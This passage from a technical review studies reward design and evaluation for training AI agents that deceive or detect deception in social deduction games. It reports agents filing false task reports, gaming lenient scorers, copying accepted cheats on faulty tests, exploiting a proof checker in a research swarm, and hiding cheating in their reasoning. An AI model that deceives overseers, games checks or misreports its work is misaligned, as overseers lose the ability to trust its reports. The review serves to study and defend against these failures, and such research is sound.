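Rewarding a listener for the accuracy of the probability it assigns to each player is usually better than rewarding it for accusing, and the listening loss in Among Us does this. If the listener's true estimate is $p$ and it reports $q$, its expected loss under a logarithmic score is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q=p$. The listener therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its suspicions, and the designer can decide separately how sure the listener should be before it votes.

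### What a lie is worth

The deceiver's reward needs the same arithmetic, because it determines how much deception the listener will face. If an undetected lie earns $g$, a detected one costs $P$ and the chance of detection is $d$, a lie is worth

$$(1-d)g-dP.$$

It loses money only if the penalty exceeds $g(1-d)/d$.

An independent researcher tried a version of this and published preliminary results online. A guide agent manages two builders that succeed at 90% of their tasks, and it reports finished tasks to an overseer, which checks 30% of reports. The guide gains 100 points of reward for an undetected false report and loses 50 for a detected one, so a lie earns it $0.7\times100-0.3\times50=55$ on average. At this rate of checking, the penalty would have to exceed $0.7\times100/0.3\approx233$, over four times its actual value, for lying to reduce the guide's expected reward.

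After five million training steps, the guide filed about 59 false reports and completed about 50 real tasks per episode, so around 54% of its reports were lies. The researcher found this surprising because honest work was easy and earned a larger reward than lying, at about 90 per task. But a false report required no work from the builders, so the guide could file it in addition to the true ones. Each lie therefore added about 55 to the guide's total reward. If every lie had replaced an honest report, honesty would have earned more under the same rewards.

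The 54% figure deserves little weight. It comes from one self-published run that nobody has replicated, and a forum's automatic filter rejected the write-up under its rule against text that relies on language models. The stated payoffs also don't account for the results. Fifty tasks at 100 each and 59 lies at 55 each come to over 8,200, but the reported average was 5,131. Early in training the average was −4,570, although honest reports and lies should both have had positive average payoffs. The environment must have reduced rewards in other ways. However, the calculation of what a lie is worth doesn't depend on the run.

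In co-training, the chance of detection changes as the listener learns. With these payoffs, lying remains worthwhile until the listener catches two thirds of all lies. Beyond that point, a deceiver that learns well should stop lying, and the listener will have few lies left to practise on. A larger penalty would make the deceiver stop sooner, when the listener was still worse at catching lies.

Deception can also spread when it is neither directly rewarded nor penalized. For *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the Bidding Arena, in which two language-model agents compete for a client's contract. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior architect who needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o,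 sees only what the bidders say. A separate auditor with access to the facts counts falsehoods but doesn't influence the outcome.

After a session, an agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions once, with no other training. Among agents whose instructions didn't mention deception, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six models tested. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%. The agents were already lying in at least 84% of sessions before the revision, so competition didn't create the deception but made it more frequent within sessions.

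Win rates rose too, from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%. These figures are hard to interpret because the client is instructed to choose one of two bidders, yet in the single-turn results used as the baseline, no model won more than 12% of its sessions from either position. Ying and colleagues also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few agents using a different strategy could not displace it. A single revision can't establish that, and honesty was not always a losing policy. On a smaller set of ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract after a revision that told it not to lie, although about 40% of its turns still contained falsehoods.

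The design of the client explains much of the result. Under its instructions, the client checks whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it never finds out whether the winner delivered. A bidder that can't meet the deadline therefore has a strong incentive to promise that it will. If a team also trained the client and rewarded it for choosing the bid that best matched its requirements on paper, the client's average reward would rise as the bidders learned to lie more boldly, because it would receive better and better promises.

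### Rewards for working out who is who

Despite these risks, designers keep adding intermediate rewards because rewarding only wins often teaches agents very little. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first trained one model on outcomes alone. It played among fixed, untrained models and received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

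The reward in Werewolf peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while in One Night Werewolf, a shorter variant of Werewolf, it finished roughly where it had started. The best result was in Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and the policies they pass give clues about their loyalties. The reward there averaged 0.61 and ended at 0.63. The trained model played both innocent and adversary roles, so even a steady rise in reward wouldn't have shown whether it was learning to detect deception or to deceive.

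Outcome-only training worked better when the outcome depended on one judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained the model separately in each of four Avalon roles. Only the Assassin, who makes the evil side's final guess at Merlin's identity, showed a clear and lasting improvement. It also stopped saying much, often giving brief agreement until the final guess. Learning remained erratic for Merlin and the other two roles, where winning depended on many players' votes and speeches.

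Rewarding models directly for working out hidden roles from game transcripts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Accuracy improved in all four repeated Werewolf runs, by 15 to 36 percentage points. The improvement was larger when there was more evidence. One model's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed wolves and wrongly suspected villagers, rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of the game and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. If the model had only learned how many wolves to expect, there would be no reason for its score to rise so much more on the later days.

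The DeepSeek-7B result for Avalon is unfinished. In early runs, the model got better at finding evil players but wrongly suspected more good ones, which is the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls. Zhang and colleagues switched to a reward for plain accuracy and started again. In their preprint, they call the published DeepSeek curve for Avalon a "placeholder" until the new run is complete, so it shouldn't count as evidence. A model can also exploit a reward for plain accuracy. In a five-player game with two evil players, a model that calls everyone good is right 60% of the time.

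Their last experiment trained every player on one side over complete games. Writing $w$ for the weight of each part, the reward was

$$R=w_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}}+w_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}}+w_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}}-w_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}}-w_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}.$$

The first term rewards correct beliefs about hidden roles, which players report privately. The second rewards messages that move other players' votes in the intended direction, and the third rewards useful events such as exiling a wolf. The two penalties are for badly formatted answers and for illegally revealing secret information. Zhang and colleagues recorded the win rate but left it out of the reward, partly because it had been an unstable signal in early runs and partly so it could serve as an outside test.

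The method did very well by that test. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. Scores for identifying hidden roles rose in all three games.

The win rate is not fully independent of the reward, because the village wins Werewolf by getting rid of the wolves and the reward includes a term for exiling them. The experiment also does not show that the denser reward caused the improvement over outcome-only training, because the earlier runs trained one player in changing roles, while these trained a whole side. Several copies of one model have far more control over a vote than a single player does, and they can develop conventions together. A fair comparison would train the same side against the same opponents twice, changing only the reward.

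The trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine different models playing the wolves, so they had not just memorised one opponent's habits. But none of those wolves had trained against these villagers, and one that had might have found a weakness.

Blinded ratings of complete games offer some further support. The average score for how well players judged hidden roles rose from 1.35 to 2.25 out of 5. In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained players scored higher in 32, the same in 34 and lower in 8. Zhang and colleagues say the raters were people, but one of their checks excludes games in which the opponent overlapped with "the evaluator model family", which suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the ratings. Either way, the gain in judgement is modest compared with the rise in win rate from 10% to nearly 100%.

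### Are denser rewards worth the risk?

The best argument for dense rewards is that they give feedback on individual decisions. A reward for naming the imposter credits a crewmate that votes correctly even if it loses the game, which a reward for winning does not. Sarkar et al. and Zhang et al. both got far better play by adding such rewards, and there is little reason to expect a small model to learn good judgement from wins and losses alone.

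But agents can earn each added reward in ways its designer didn't intend. For example, the influence term in Zhang and colleagues' reward rewards a villager in Werewolf when others follow its lead towards exiling a wolf, so it can also reward fabricated evidence, as the speaking reward did in Among Us. The same kind of reward also trains better deceivers. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a player allied with the werewolf for drawing votes away from it, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B, though by only about 4 to 17 points for the other four models.

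Influence without good judgement can even harm the agent's own side, because a more persuasive player does more damage when it suspects the wrong person. In another test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the instructions that untrained models received. Qwen3-4B's villagers won 21% of their games with no special instructions, 12% when told to plan how to influence the others, and 34% when also told to estimate everyone's role.

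Rewards for private beliefs seem safer, since no other player sees the answer and a false accusation can't earn anything. But if they count towards the reward for the whole game, a crew could raise its average belief score by making games last longer, because roles are easier to identify on later days, so game length is worth recording. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this problem by training the survey answers directly as predictions, so crewmates got no reward for steering the game towards easier questions.

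Evaluations of runs with dense rewards should plot each part of the reward separately, along with the final outcome. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate and the influence score kept rising while the score for identifying roles became less steady. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents' inferences may have become noisier or more selective late in training. A graph of only the combined reward or only the win rate would not have shown this. Even if the win rate is held out of the reward, a team that tries twenty sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest win rate is still optimizing for wins. It would then need a new test that it hadn't used to choose the weights.

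## Checking whether the scorer pays for the real task

In Among Us and Werewolf, a program can calculate rewards from the game's log, which lists every player's role. Other training runs need a scorer to judge each episode, often a language model that grades the transcript. For example, a designer might ask a model to grade how sensibly each villager responded to the werewolves' claims. Sensible responses are reasonable to reward, but some grades will be wrong, and training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high grade, including behaviour that was graded too generously.

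The basic check is to log a second score that is closer to the truth and keep it out of training altogether. It shouldn't affect the agents' rewards, and the team shouldn't use it to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Suppose the scorer gives episode $j$ a reward $r_j$ between 0 and 1, and $y_j$ is 1 if the agent really succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The over-reward gap at time $t$ is the average difference over the same $n$ episodes:

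$$G_t=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-y_j).$$

Any change in the average reward is then the change in the true success rate plus the change in the gap. If the villagers' average grade rises from 0.55 to 0.75 while the share of claims they judge correctly rises from 50% to 52%, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.23, and only 2 of the 20 points gained in the average grade are real improvement.

The size of the gap at one moment is a limited guide to the scorer's quality. A scorer that adds 0.2 to every grade has a gap of 0.2, but it still ranks all episodes correctly, so agents learn much the same thing as they would from correct grades. A scorer that gives every episode 0.6 has no gap for a team that succeeds 60% of the time, even though it gives successes and failures the same grade. It therefore helps to record the average grades for successes and failures separately, and to track whether the gap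 grows.

### Runs in which the gap grew

Researchers seldom know the true reward for every episode, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which they do. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a language model explains the decision by citing the facts it identifies as responsible. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which facts mattered in each case. The true reward is high when the model cites those facts and few others.

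They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on deliberately flawed scorers while logging the true reward of every answer. One scorer checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. By the end of training, the average grade it gave was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the same model was trained on the exact reward instead, the true reward rose to 0.871. Under the lenient scorer, the model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough. This is the same mistake as rewarding a listener for correct accusations without penalizing false ones.

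Another scorer checked only whether the answer named the right decision. Its gap in tests before training was 0.629, compared with 0.239 for the lenient scorer, yet it did slightly less damage, and the true reward ended at 0.714. Nearly every answer earned full marks almost from the start. The training algorithm learns from differences between the rewards of several answers to the same question, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A scorer that merged a few similar facts did no harm.

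These results come from small models and one unusual kind of task. The lenient scorer did damage in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied too much to predict from the original experiment.

When nobody can compute the true score, a stronger scorer's judgment can stand in for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a scoring model decided which ones the answer met. The scorer was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies also graded the answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

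At every checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, the researchers took the criteria that the scorer had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

The over-reward gap includes every mistake the scorer makes, including those it made before training began, while the exploitation rate covers only what the model has recently learned to get credit for. With the weak scorer, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong scorer, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

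A separate medical benchmark supports the panel's verdict. The model trained on the weak scorer scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not show this decline, since it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

Comparing a scorer with a better scorer can miss problems because both may apply the wrong standard. In the runs with the strong scorer, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. A listener could go wrong in a similar way. If the scorer and the ground-truth score both count votes against the imposter, comparing them can't show that a crewmate votes correctly for reasons unrelated to what anyone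 told it.

### Sharing one reward among a team

When a team of agents earns a single reward, the designer also has to decide how much of it each agent gets. In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park tested whether this decision affects the over-reward gap.

Three agents, each a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its own small set of trainable weights, discuss a programming problem in a group chat that their instructions describe as private. They have eight turns to agree on a program. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, acts as judge. It reads the conversation and the program and gives a reward $r_w$ between 0 and 1, but it never sees the tests that show whether the program works. A separate computer runs those tests and logs the result, which training never uses. Park compared three rules for the reward $r_i$ that agent $i$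 receives:

- **Shared reward:** $r_i=r_w$, so every agent gets the team's full reward.
- **Counterfactual credit:** $r_i=r_w-\tilde r_w^{(i)}$, where $\tilde r_w^{(i)}$ is the judge's reward after agent $i$ produces a new contribution and the others' contributions stay the same.
- **Per-agent grades:** $r_i=s_i$, where $s_i$ is a grade the judge gives directly to agent $i$.

If the judge gives a team 0.8 but would have given it 0.7 with a fresh contribution from the first agent, that agent's counterfactual credit is 0.1. Park trained each kind of team five times from different random seeds, for 240 steps each time. Park also trained a single agent for comparison and tested them all on 50 new problems. The ranges in the table are standard errors across the five runs.

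| Rule | Judge's reward | True pass rate | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Per-agent grades | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Anyone who chose among the three teams by the judge's reward would have picked the team with shared rewards over the team that solved the most problems.

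The judge was bad at telling working programs from failing ones. Across all the tests, it gave working programs an average of 0.73 and failing programs 0.61. Almost all its errors were grades that were too high. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 on 40.5% of tasks, and gave a working program less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. The judge's explanation for one high grade praised the team's understanding, discussion and peer review, although the program had failed its test. A model that grades villagers on how they handle lies could easily make the same mistake and reward them for sounding careful.

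Counterfactual credit may help by removing rewards that an agent would get anyway. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to any team that holds a polite, orderly discussion. Every agent receives that 0.2 under the shared rule, but it cancels out under counterfactual credit if the agent's replacement contribution would have been just as polite. The agent then gains only by achieving something its usual behaviour wouldn't, such as finding the bug.

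But what counts as an improvement still depends on the judge. If a contribution makes a broken program look more convincing, the judge's reward rises and the agent gets credit for the increase. The speaking reward in Among Us also rewarded each player based on the change its message caused, and crewmates still invented evidence.

Some of the difference in the table is also a matter of arithmetic, since a team that fails less often gives the judge fewer failures to overpay. If the judge gave every team 0.73 for successes and 0.61 for failures, a team with pass rate $p$ would have a gap of

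$$0.73p+0.61(1-p)-p=0.61-0.88p.$$

That is 0.08 for the counterfactual team and 0.19 for the team with per-agent grades. About half of the 0.22 difference between their gaps would therefore appear even if neither team had learned to please the judge. The other half suggests that the judge gave one team higher scores than the other for work of the same quality.

Park says that the effect grows with training, but the evidence is weak. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under per-agent grades, so the difference between the two gaps only rose from 0.21 to 0.22. The counterfactual team's pass rate on the new problems also stayed at 0.60, and its gap narrowed because the judge's reward fell.

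Park writes that the algorithm multiplies the agent's advantage by $r_i$. The advantage is positive if the team's attempt scored above the average of four attempts at the same problem and negative if it scored below. Counterfactual credit can be negative too. Taken literally, this rule would encourage an agent to repeat a contribution that lowered the reward of a below-average attempt, because the product of two negatives is positive. The wording may just be loose, but if it is accurate, the rule doesn't work the way the simple explanation suggests.

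There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The project hasn't been peer reviewed, it tested one pair of models on one kind of task, and the counterfactual team's lead over the shared-reward team in true pass rate is only about one and a half standard errors. Counterfactual credit also requires the judge to score an extra version of the episode for each agent. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others, so anyone who wants to use the rule in a game with imposters would need to test it there.

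### One cheat and many high scores

High rewards for nearly all of a hundred agents would be strong evidence if each agent had reached its score independently. But agents that can see one another's work may all be using something that one of them found.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions prohibited them from getting around the test and told them to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed by getting around the test had cheated.

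When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This comparison appears to come from teams whose records filled up as they worked, so it probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. When a problem is easy to cheat on, an agent is more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. In a later experiment, Vaid wrote the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats in them. The effect was still very large. The same model cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheats in the record and 96% of the time with one.

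Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a language model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown these cheats went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

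It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a second problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%), but most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30% of agents were doing it, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

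GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

All of Vaid's agents had fixed weights. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, began with agents that had learned to cheat in training. They trained four models on programming problems using an evaluator with known weaknesses, and used a stricter evaluator only for auditing. When the instructions described the weaknesses, the models' pass rate rose on the weak evaluator but stayed near zero on the strict one.

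A gap also opened in a second version, where the instructions didn't mention the weaknesses and the models had instead learned about them from documents before this training. Two of the models sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mostly by cheating in another way that it didn't cover, so even a score that a team treats as the truth needs checking.

Reading the agents' reasoning was not a reliable substitute, because it concealed or disguised the cheating in nearly every case for two of the four models and in about 30% of cases for the other two.

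Hu and colleagues then showed work by two of these trained agents to other models without that training. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its own submissions after seeing examples from one of the agents, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Most of the smaller open models also stayed near zero, possibly because they couldn't carry out the cheat. On hard problems, cheating sometimes persisted along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. They also found that systems that assigned work to agents could come to favour the ones that cheated.

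Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes cheating that nobody planted. As Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to prove, along with a message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. The method spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34. The checker therefore counted every problem as solved when the true figure was 52%, an over-reward gap of 0.48.

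About 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% who had started out honestly. Another 24% reported the cheating or warned others, and 62% never knew about it. According to The Indian Express, both the cheating and the opposition to it arose without human intervention. Some objectors tested the checker's weakness themselves, filed formal complaints and suggested repairs. But they had no power to remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring their complaints as they came in. Anyone auditing a training run should therefore read what the agents report about one another as well as their scores. These percentages come from a single group of agents built from one model and could be quite different in another run.

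These studies show cheating spreading through what agents read as they interact, but not through weight updates. The agents trained by Hu and colleagues each learned to cheat separately, and the models that later copied them did so without further training. Both could happen in co-training. An agent might copy a cheat from a teammate, earn a high reward and become more likely to repeat it after the next update. If all the agents share one set of weights, an update prompted by one agent's discovery changes them all, even if they never exchange a message. It therefore makes sense to treat agents that share weights or a record as one source of evidence, and to compare groups that have trained separately.

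### Stress-testing the scorer

A team can look for weaknesses in a scorer before training begins by giving it examples whose true quality is already known. Arunkumar and colleagues did this with answers to 60 cases, ranging from accurate to padded to plainly wrong. They measured each scorer's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting as half. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $V$ is the scorer's grade, and answer $b$ is truly better than answer $a$, this is

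$$P\left(V(a)>V(b)\mid r^*(a)<r^*(b)\right)+\tfrac12P\left(V(a)=V(b)\mid r^*(a)<r^*(b)\right).$$

A perfect scorer has a selection error of 0, and a random one has an error of 0.5. The scorer that graded only the decision had an error of 0.504, and the lenient one 0.208. Adding the same amount to every grade doesn't change selection error, so it complements the over-reward gap. Combined with the direction of the scorer's errors and a short trial run, selection error predicted the kind of failure that would follow, but not reliably its severity.

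A similar test for a listener's scorer could use two transcripts of the same game, in which Red lies and Purple tells the truth. Yellow rejects Red's story and accepts Purple's in the first transcript, but rejects both in the second. A scorer that gives the second transcript an equal or higher grade will do nothing to prevent blanket suspicion. Another pair could keep Yellow's decisions and reasons the same but make Yellow sound more thoughtful in one version. Both versions should get the same grade, but a judge like Park's would probably grade them differently.

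A stress test assumes that its writers know the right answer for every example and that the examples resemble what the agents will later produce. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence for the second assumption. They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error and found that the scorers often gave credit for meeting half of a requirement, for something the answer never stated, or for merely being on the right topic. The proportions of each error type hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and strong scorers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Examples based on those errors would therefore have stayed relevant throughout training. But trained agents can also find weaknesses nobody thought of, as happened with Google DeepMind's proof checker, so a team should repeat the test with transcripts from late in the run.

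### Training for the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to accept that the scorer has unknown faults and train a policy that would do reasonably well whatever they are. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) developed a method for this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. It builds on the definition of reward hacking that uses the correlation between a proxy and the true reward.

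Take a reference policy, such as the listener before co-training, and rescale the scorer's reward so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. Call the result $P$. The method assumes that the true reward $R$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $P$ as long as the agent follows the reference policy. Many different rewards fit this description. The method considers all of them and looks for the policy that does best under whichever one is worst for it:

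$$\max_\pi\,\min_{R}\,J(\pi,R),$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $R$.

The inner minimum turns out to have a simple form. After the same rescaling, every candidate for the true reward can be written as

$$R=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a part the scorer misses, uncorrelated with $P$ under the reference policy. The worst possible $Z$ penalizes exactly those changes in behaviour that weren't needed to raise $P$. The objective therefore becomes

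$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ is the new policy's average reward from the scorer, and $\chi^2$ measures how much that policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. If the assumptions hold, the true reward must improve by at least this amount, in units of its standard deviation.

For example, suppose training raises the scorer's reward by one standard deviation and $\chi^2=2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is $0.9-0.44=0.46$. With a correlation of 0.4, it is $0.4-0.92=-0.52$, so the policy might have become considerably worse. The same rise in reward can therefore be good evidence of improvement or almost none, depending on how good the scorer was to begin with and how much the agent changed to get it.

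Liu and colleagues tested the method on five single-agent tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model. It achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. They chose the correlation for each task by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. An audit is still needed to estimate the actual correlation, because that requires true scores for at least a sample of episodes.

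The guarantee also assumes that the new policy only takes actions the reference policy would sometimes take in the same situation. If it takes any others, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward could be. Some trained policies did take other actions, and Liu and colleagues left those episodes out of their worst-case figures and reported separately how common they were.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy in co-training. A deceiver that learns a new kind of lie can put the listener in situations the reference policy never encountered, even if the listener hasn't changed. A scorer that was fairly accurate on clumsy early lies may also be much less accurate on skilful ones, so the team would have to measure the correlation again as the deceiver improved. And because the method discourages unfamiliar behaviour, it could hinder a listener that was learning a better way to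 check what others say.

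## Confirming that there was deception to resist

A listener can earn a high reward, even from an accurate scorer, without ever facing a good lie. The imposter may have stopped lying because the crew caught it too often, or it may never have learned to lie well. Before concluding that the crew resists deception, researchers need to know how often the imposter tried to mislead it, and how well those attempts would have worked on a crew without the training. They can measure this in several ways, but most also pick up things other than deception.

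### Counting the deceiver's wins

The simplest measure is the deceiver's win rate, which needs only the results of the games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, rate language models by Deception Elo, named after the rating system for chess players. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, summarize the finding that models built for reasoning often excel at producing deception but lag at detecting it.

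An imposter can also win without misleading anyone, for example by killing crewmates before they finish their chores. Outcomes can be similar whether or not anyone deceives. In the Four Bridges game, one agent knows which of four rooms is deadly. Casey and colleagues found that this agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, with little difference between honest and deceptive behaviour. At least one other agent entered the death room in 94% of runs, and in 81% of those where the informed agent named that room outright. Yet the rate of deception ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models.

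### Separating the deceiver's skill from everyone else's

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces Mini-Mafia, a small version of Mafia (also called Werewolf) designed to find out how much each player contributes to the result. The game has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors speak twice each and then vote. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the result tends to depend on which of them the remaining villager believes.

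If $p$ is the probability that the mafioso wins, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=v\,(m-d),\qquad\text{where}\quad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If the two speakers are equally skilled, or if $v$ is zero, then $p$ is one half. If $d$ exceeds $m$ by 1, the mafioso wins 27% of games when $v=1$ and 12% when $v=2$.

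Costa and Vicente fitted this formula to 14,000 games among ten language models, 100 for each of 140 combinations. For combinations they had left out of the fitting, the formula's squared errors were 77% smaller than those from always guessing 50%.

Their raw results show how the separation works. GPT-4.1 Mini is the villager in every row of this table, so $v$ stays the same.

| Mafioso | Detective | Mafia wins in 100 games | Logit |
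|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 37 | −0.53 |
| Grok 3 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Grok 3 Mini | 21 | −1.32 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Grok 3 Mini | 32 | −0.75 |

Switching the mafioso to Grok 3 Mini raises the logit by 0.41, and switching the detective lowers it by 0.79. If the formula holds, switching both should give $-0.53+0.41-0.79=-0.91$, which is a win rate of 29%. The actual rate was 32%.

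By this calculation, the deceiver improved but the detective improved more, so the mafia's win rate still fell from 37% in the first row to 32% in the last. Each figure comes from 100 games and could easily be off by five points. The deceiver probably did improve, though, because Grok 3 Mini won more often than GPT-4.1 Mini as the mafioso against all five pairs of opponents that both models faced.

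The same calculation can be far off. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the villager and Mistral 7B in both other roles, it predicted that the mafia would win 26% of games, but they won 48%. Costa and Vicente derived the formula as an approximation for small differences in skill, and they found the largest errors where it predicted that the mafia would usually win.

They call $v$ the villager's capability at detection, but it shouldn't be treated as resistance to deception. In the formula, a higher $v$ makes the villager side more reliably with the more skilled speaker, so the villager votes wrongly more often when the mafioso is more skilled than the detective. The results include such a case. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager of the ten models, and when it also played the other two roles, the mafia won only 8 games in 100. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced it as the detective, the mafia won 72. In about 70%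 of its games, Llama failed to reveal that it was the detective, so the villager often had little to go on except the mafioso's story.

The team can't separate the three skills using an ordinary training log, for the same reason that it can't use one to split a rise in reward between the crew and the imposter. It has to save versions from different stages of training and mix them. It should also keep one unchanged model in the set, because adding the same amount to every $m$ and every $d$ doesn't change any of the predictions.

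Small features of the game, such as speaking order, also affect the win rate. The mafioso won 41% of games when it spoke last, compared with 35% overall, so a change in speaking order during training could look like an improvement in the deceiver.

### Labelling individual statements

A more direct approach is to label each statement as deceptive or honest and calculate the share that are deceptive. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had the speakers label their own statements. Their game of Werewolf has four villagers, two werewolves, a doctor who can protect one player each night, and a seer who can learn one player's role each night. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether and how it was deceptive, and the other players recorded how suspicious they found it.

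These labels are nearly useless for finding the werewolves, who marked 76% of their statements as deceptive, while villagers marked 71%. The gap should have been much larger if the labels tracked the deception that a listener needs to resist. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often counted hedging or cautious omissions as deception. This labeling is honest, but it makes the two roles hard to distinguish.

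The paper's overall deception rates also conflict. The abstract gives 31% of turns for the werewolves, the results section gives 69% for all speakers, and the table of deception types implies 40%. The choice of figure affects how one judges the listeners. About 72% of the statements that players flagged were deceptive according to their speakers, but if about 70% of all statements were deceptive, a player who flagged statements at random would do almost as well.

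Self-labelling is particularly risky in co-training because the deceiver's weights change throughout the run, and how it describes its own behaviour can change with them. If the rate of self-labelled deception falls, the deceiver may be lying less, or it may have started to describe the same lies as strategy.

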